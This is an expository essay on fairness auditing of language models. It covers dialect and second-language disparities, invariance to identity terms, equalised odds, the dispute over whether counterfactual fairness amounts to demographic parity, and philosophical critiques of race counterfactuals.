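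Kondapally and colleagues then trained the models to give both versions of a tweet the score that the standard English version had received on its own. This reduced the gap for some traits when the models rated one tweet at a time, but the improvement did not consistently carry over to side-by-side ratings. The training did not cover prompts that contain both tweets. This inconsistency matters in hiring, for example, where an employer may ask a model to rank candidates.

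Dialect also affects whether answers are correct. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) converted exam questions from the MMLU benchmark into African American English and found that accuracy fell by an average of 15.5% in social science and 18.2% in the humanities. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) took questions that models had answered correctly in standard English and rewrote them in African American or Singaporean English. Accuracy fell by 7 to 20 percentage points on MMLU and by 5 to 16 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Selecting only correctly answered questions overstates the effect of dialect, because accuracy that starts at 100% can only fall when the wording changes. The drops were smaller when all questions were included.

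People writing in a second language face a similar disadvantage. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, had a language model translate real Chinese prompts into English at different levels of fluency, then gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 open models. They rated fluency from 1 to 4 on several dimensions, such as vocabulary and organisation. Each extra point on a dimension they analysed raised response quality by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale. The models rarely copied spelling mistakes, but their responses reflected weak organisation and vocabulary. The prompts only imitate what learners write, and the language model grader agreed only moderately with human raters (a correlation of 0.55).

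These differences are smaller than the 30 points in the worked example. If the two styles differed by 10 points, the same two groups would be 5 points apart, which would still affect many people if millions use the model.

An auditor can also compare prompts that differ only in dialect, as Tonneau and colleagues did. But translating a prompt changes most of its words, which makes it harder to separate the effect of dialect from the effect of rewording. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, also found that dialect and stated identity can shift a model's answers in different directions, so results for one can't substitute for results for the other.

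### Poor answers and unequal benefits

Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, points out that a predictor that flips a coin for everyone is counterfactually fair. Silva, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, doesn't see this as a flaw. The definition restricts how a predictor may use information about people, and the designer must separately try to make the predictor accurate.

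A language model that gives everyone useless advice can still be invariant to identity terms, so an auditor needs to report the quality of the answers for each identity term as well as the difference between them.

Even good advice can be riskier for one person than for another. Silva describes a business owner from an ethnic minority who applies for a loan in a community where prejudice may drive customers away. A counterfactually fair prediction does not penalize the owner for their ethnicity, but the business is still more likely to fail. If a chatbot advised this owner and a white competitor to borrow the same amount, its outputs would be identical, but this owner would face the greater risk. Silva suggests that governments, charities or lenders could bear more of the cost of failure, which no change to the model's output can achieve. He does not conclude that the bank should refuse the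 loan.

A writing tool that continued everyone's text in standard English would treat all writers alike, but those who write in African American English wouldn't get text in their own voice. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) gave six models a passage in either African American or standard English and measured the probability they assigned to continuations in each. All six assigned higher probability to standard English continuations, even after a passage in African American English. When the models had to choose between two continuations, however, Gemma 3 picked the one in African American English 63.4% of the time after a passage in that dialect.

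### Terms, prompts and turns outside the test

Garg and colleagues used a list of 50 identity terms, which form 1,225 pairs. If invariance is exact, an auditor only needs to compare one reference term with each of the other 49, because two terms that match the reference must match each other. If each term's score can differ from the reference by up to ε, these comparisons guarantee only that any two terms differ by at most 2ε, because one could score ε above the reference and the other ε below it.

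Comparisons within the list, however many are made, don't establish anything about terms outside it. Training on 35 of these terms reduced the gap for held-out terms by only about a sixth. Garg and colleagues also warn that a classifier that has no access to an identity term may still discriminate based on other signals associated with it. For example, a comment can mention a mosque without containing the word "Muslim".

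A difference between groups can also appear or disappear with a small change to the prompt. In the "ECE" example from Eloundou and colleagues, ChatGPT's suggestions varied with the user's name when the request was for "5" projects, but not when it was for "some". An auditor who had tried only the "some" wording would have found no bias.

Later turns in a conversation are harder to test, because users choose what to say next. Suppose a model first advises everyone to ask for a salary of $110,000, and raises this to $120,000 if the user objects that it is too low. If 70% of men and 40% of women object, the average final figure is $117,000 for men and $114,000 for women. This gap arises even though the model treats identical messages identically at every turn, because its advice depends on an objection that men make more often.

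Small differences in the model's responses can accumulate even if users in both arms reply to the same text in the same way. If the total variation distance between the two arms' response distributions is at most ε at each turn, whatever the conversation so far, the distance between the distributions of whole T-turn conversations is at most Tε. With ε = 0.02 and ten turns, the limit is 0.20, but testing only the first reply does not limit the differences in the other nine.

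Poor first replies also waste users' time. Zhou and colleagues tested only the first turn, but they point out that users who get a worse first answer need more turns to correct it. Two users could therefore end up with equally good drafts after very different amounts of work.

### Equalised odds

The writing-style example also shows how invariance and equalised odds can each hold without the other. Suppose the model now decides on loans and never approves an unqualified applicant. It approves 80% of qualified applicants who use the first style and 50% of those who use the second. Among qualified applicants, 90% of the first group and 40% of the second group use the first style.

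The model ignores identity terms, so it is invariant to them. But it approves 77% of qualified applicants in the first group and 62% in the second. Equalised odds requires these rates to be equal, so the model violates it.

Now suppose the lender raises the approval rate by 15 points for qualified applicants whose prompt names the second group. The rate for that group becomes

0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 65% = 77%.

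Equalised odds now holds, since both groups have the same true positive rate and a false positive rate of zero. But invariance fails, because changing the identity term in any qualified applicant's prompt shifts the chance of approval by 15 percentage points. The insurer in the red-car example similarly used race to cancel its effect on another variable.

The lender could satisfy both criteria by making the model assess applications in either style equally well. This requires no information about the applicant's group, but the lender would have to notice that the model handles one style worse, which swapping identity terms would not reveal.

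### Does counterfactual fairness amount to demographic parity?

Invariance to identity terms doesn't guarantee demographic parity, since an invariant model can still approve two groups at different rates, such as 77% and 62%. Researchers dispute whether the original definition of counterfactual fairness guarantees demographic parity. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that the two criteria are nearly equivalent.

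Rosenblatt and Witter first prove that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity, assuming that people's background factors have the same distribution in every group. Under this assumption, if the members of group a had belonged to group a′, they would receive the same mix of predictions as the actual members of a′. Counterfactual fairness means that changing a person's group never changes the distribution of their prediction, so it doesn't change the mix for the group as a whole. The two groups must therefore already receive the same mix.

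The argument for the other direction starts with any predictor that satisfies demographic parity and treats its prediction as if it were a person's background factor. This factor is independent of group membership because the predictions have the same distribution in every group. A new predictor that returns the factor is then counterfactually fair by construction.

Silva rejects this second argument. Calling a number a background factor doesn't show that it would have stayed the same if the person had belonged to another group. His counterexample uses a predictor that measures how far a person's score X is from the average of their own group, in standard deviations:

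Ŷ = (X − μ_A) / σ_A.

If scores follow a normal distribution in each group, this prediction has the same distribution in both, so demographic parity holds. But the predictor is counterfactually fair only if ρ = 1, where ρ is the correlation between a person's score in their own group and the score they would have had in the other. With ρ = 0.5, for example, someone who scores one standard deviation above their group's average gets a prediction of 1, but their prediction in the other group would be centred on 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.87. Nobody can observe both scores for the same person, so ρ cannot be determined from data.

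The two sides are proving partly different things. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge an earlier theorem that a predictor with demographic parity need not be counterfactually fair once the causal model is fixed, but their own result allows them to choose the causal model. Finding out how a real applicant would have fared requires a model that describes that applicant's world, so Silva's objection is stronger for this purpose.

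The first direction holds more often, but not always. Silva accepts it for a simple causal model in which group membership has no causes in common with the other variables. Kusner and colleagues had already given conditions for it in a supplement to their paper. It can fail if a predictor uses a fact that is associated with race but not caused by it, such as where a person's grandparents lived. Counterfactual fairness allows this, even though the fact may be distributed differently in different groups.

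*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity for graduate admissions at Berkeley, if nothing influences both an applicant's sex and the other variables. Under that assumption, unequal admission rates for women and men show that the process was not counterfactually fair. This is true even if every department treated women and men alike, because the original definition of counterfactual fairness also counts the effect of sex on which department an applicant chooses.

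*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, 2026) uses a causal model in which a student's underlying ability is independent of gender and can be worked out from gender and the other observed facts. In this model, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity among students of the same ability.

This is stricter than overall demographic parity, which a predictor could satisfy by favouring able men and less able women, much like the lender that Hardt and colleagues describe.

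### Can race change while everything else stays the same?

All these results assume that it makes sense to ask what would have happened to the same person if their race or sex had been different. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) finds this idea in experiments with fictitious job applicants, in formal fairness criteria and in US law. Kohler-Hausmann's *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019) argues that the idea rests on a mistake about what race is.

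Kohler-Hausmann argues against the view that discrimination is the effect of changing race alone on otherwise identical people. She accepts the constructivist theory of race, which holds that racial categories are products of history and social practice, including slavery, immigration law and segregated housing. On this theory, race is not a separate trait that someone could remove from a person without changing anything else. She compares trying to isolate the effect of race to trying to isolate the effect of being Germany instead of Uruguay. Once a researcher sets aside each country's history, institutions, culture and language, nothing recognisable as Germany or Uruguay remains.

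The problem is also conceptual, because formally identical credentials can mean different things to an employer. Suppose researchers send employers two résumés that both list a high-school diploma, one with a name associated with Black applicants and the other with a name associated with white applicants. Segregation and neglect left many Black neighbourhoods with worse schools, so an employer may read the same diploma differently. Naming an integrated school wouldn't solve this if few schools in the city are integrated.

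Kohler-Hausmann still considers such experiments valuable. In her view, they reveal discrimination because people believe that the two applicants, given what the racial categories are, should receive the same response. That belief is a moral judgement, which the experiment can't supply.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, bring this objection to algorithms. They consider three views of race:

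- If races don't exist, there is nothing to change.
- If race is a social construction, changing it for one person while holding the rest of their life fixed arguably makes no sense.
- If race is a biological attribute, the change is easy to describe, but the scientific evidence is against this view.

They conclude that counterfactual fairness may depend on the third view.

Kasirzadeh and Smart also argue that such counterfactuals are vague. For example, suppose someone claims that Nora, who earns $40,000, would have received a loan if she had not been Latina. Someone has to decide whether the imagined Nora still earns $40,000, since her ethnicity may have affected her pay, and the claim can be true or false depending on that decision. They don't call for an outright ban on counterfactuals, but they want designers to state which theory of race they have adopted, whom they consulted and which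 facts they hold fixed.

Kusner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They argued that researchers can run experiments on one aspect of race, such as how other people perceive it. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that there is no agreed account of what people perceive as race, so the same problem arises. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) note that causal inference researchers now predominantly define the effect of race as the effect of perceived race.

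Silva agrees that race has many parts and that no single intervention obviously controls all of them, but he argues that this doesn't rule out meaningful aspects of race as causes. This is a fair reply to anyone who says that race can never be a cause, but it doesn't settle which aspects a fairness test should change or why a difference in the results would be wrong.

Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024), in *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, try to avoid the problem by keeping each person's group fixed and asking what else would have had to be different for that person to get a different result. Suppose an employer offers a job to anyone who belongs to the majority group or has the right qualifications. A rejected minority applicant could have got the job only by being qualified, while a majority applicant would have got it with or without the qualifications.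 Comparing the two shows the unfairness without requiring us to imagine anyone with a different race.

### Changing words instead of people

Garg and colleagues answer Kohler-Hausmann's objection by pointing out that they change only words. Replacing "gay" with "straight" in a comment is well defined and repeatable, and it requires no theory of what sexual orientation is. The result shows whether the model's output depends on that word in that comment.

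This answers the objection that the change is impossible, but Kohler-Hausmann's point about the diploma still applies. If a tester replaces Emily with Lakisha on a résumé, a model may interpret the school, the address and the gaps in employment differently, and the measured effect includes all of these differences. The test can show that the name changed the output, but calling that change discrimination requires an argument that the two applicants should have been treated alike.

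Anyone who gives this reply also concedes that the test covers only a model's use of words. Kusner and colleagues' counterfactual is broader because it is about a person, who might have learned a different dialect and asked different questions as a member of another group. The model that gives good answers to 77% of one group's prompts and 62% of the other's therefore passes Garg and colleagues' test, but it would generally fail Kusner and colleagues' test if belonging to a group influences how people write.
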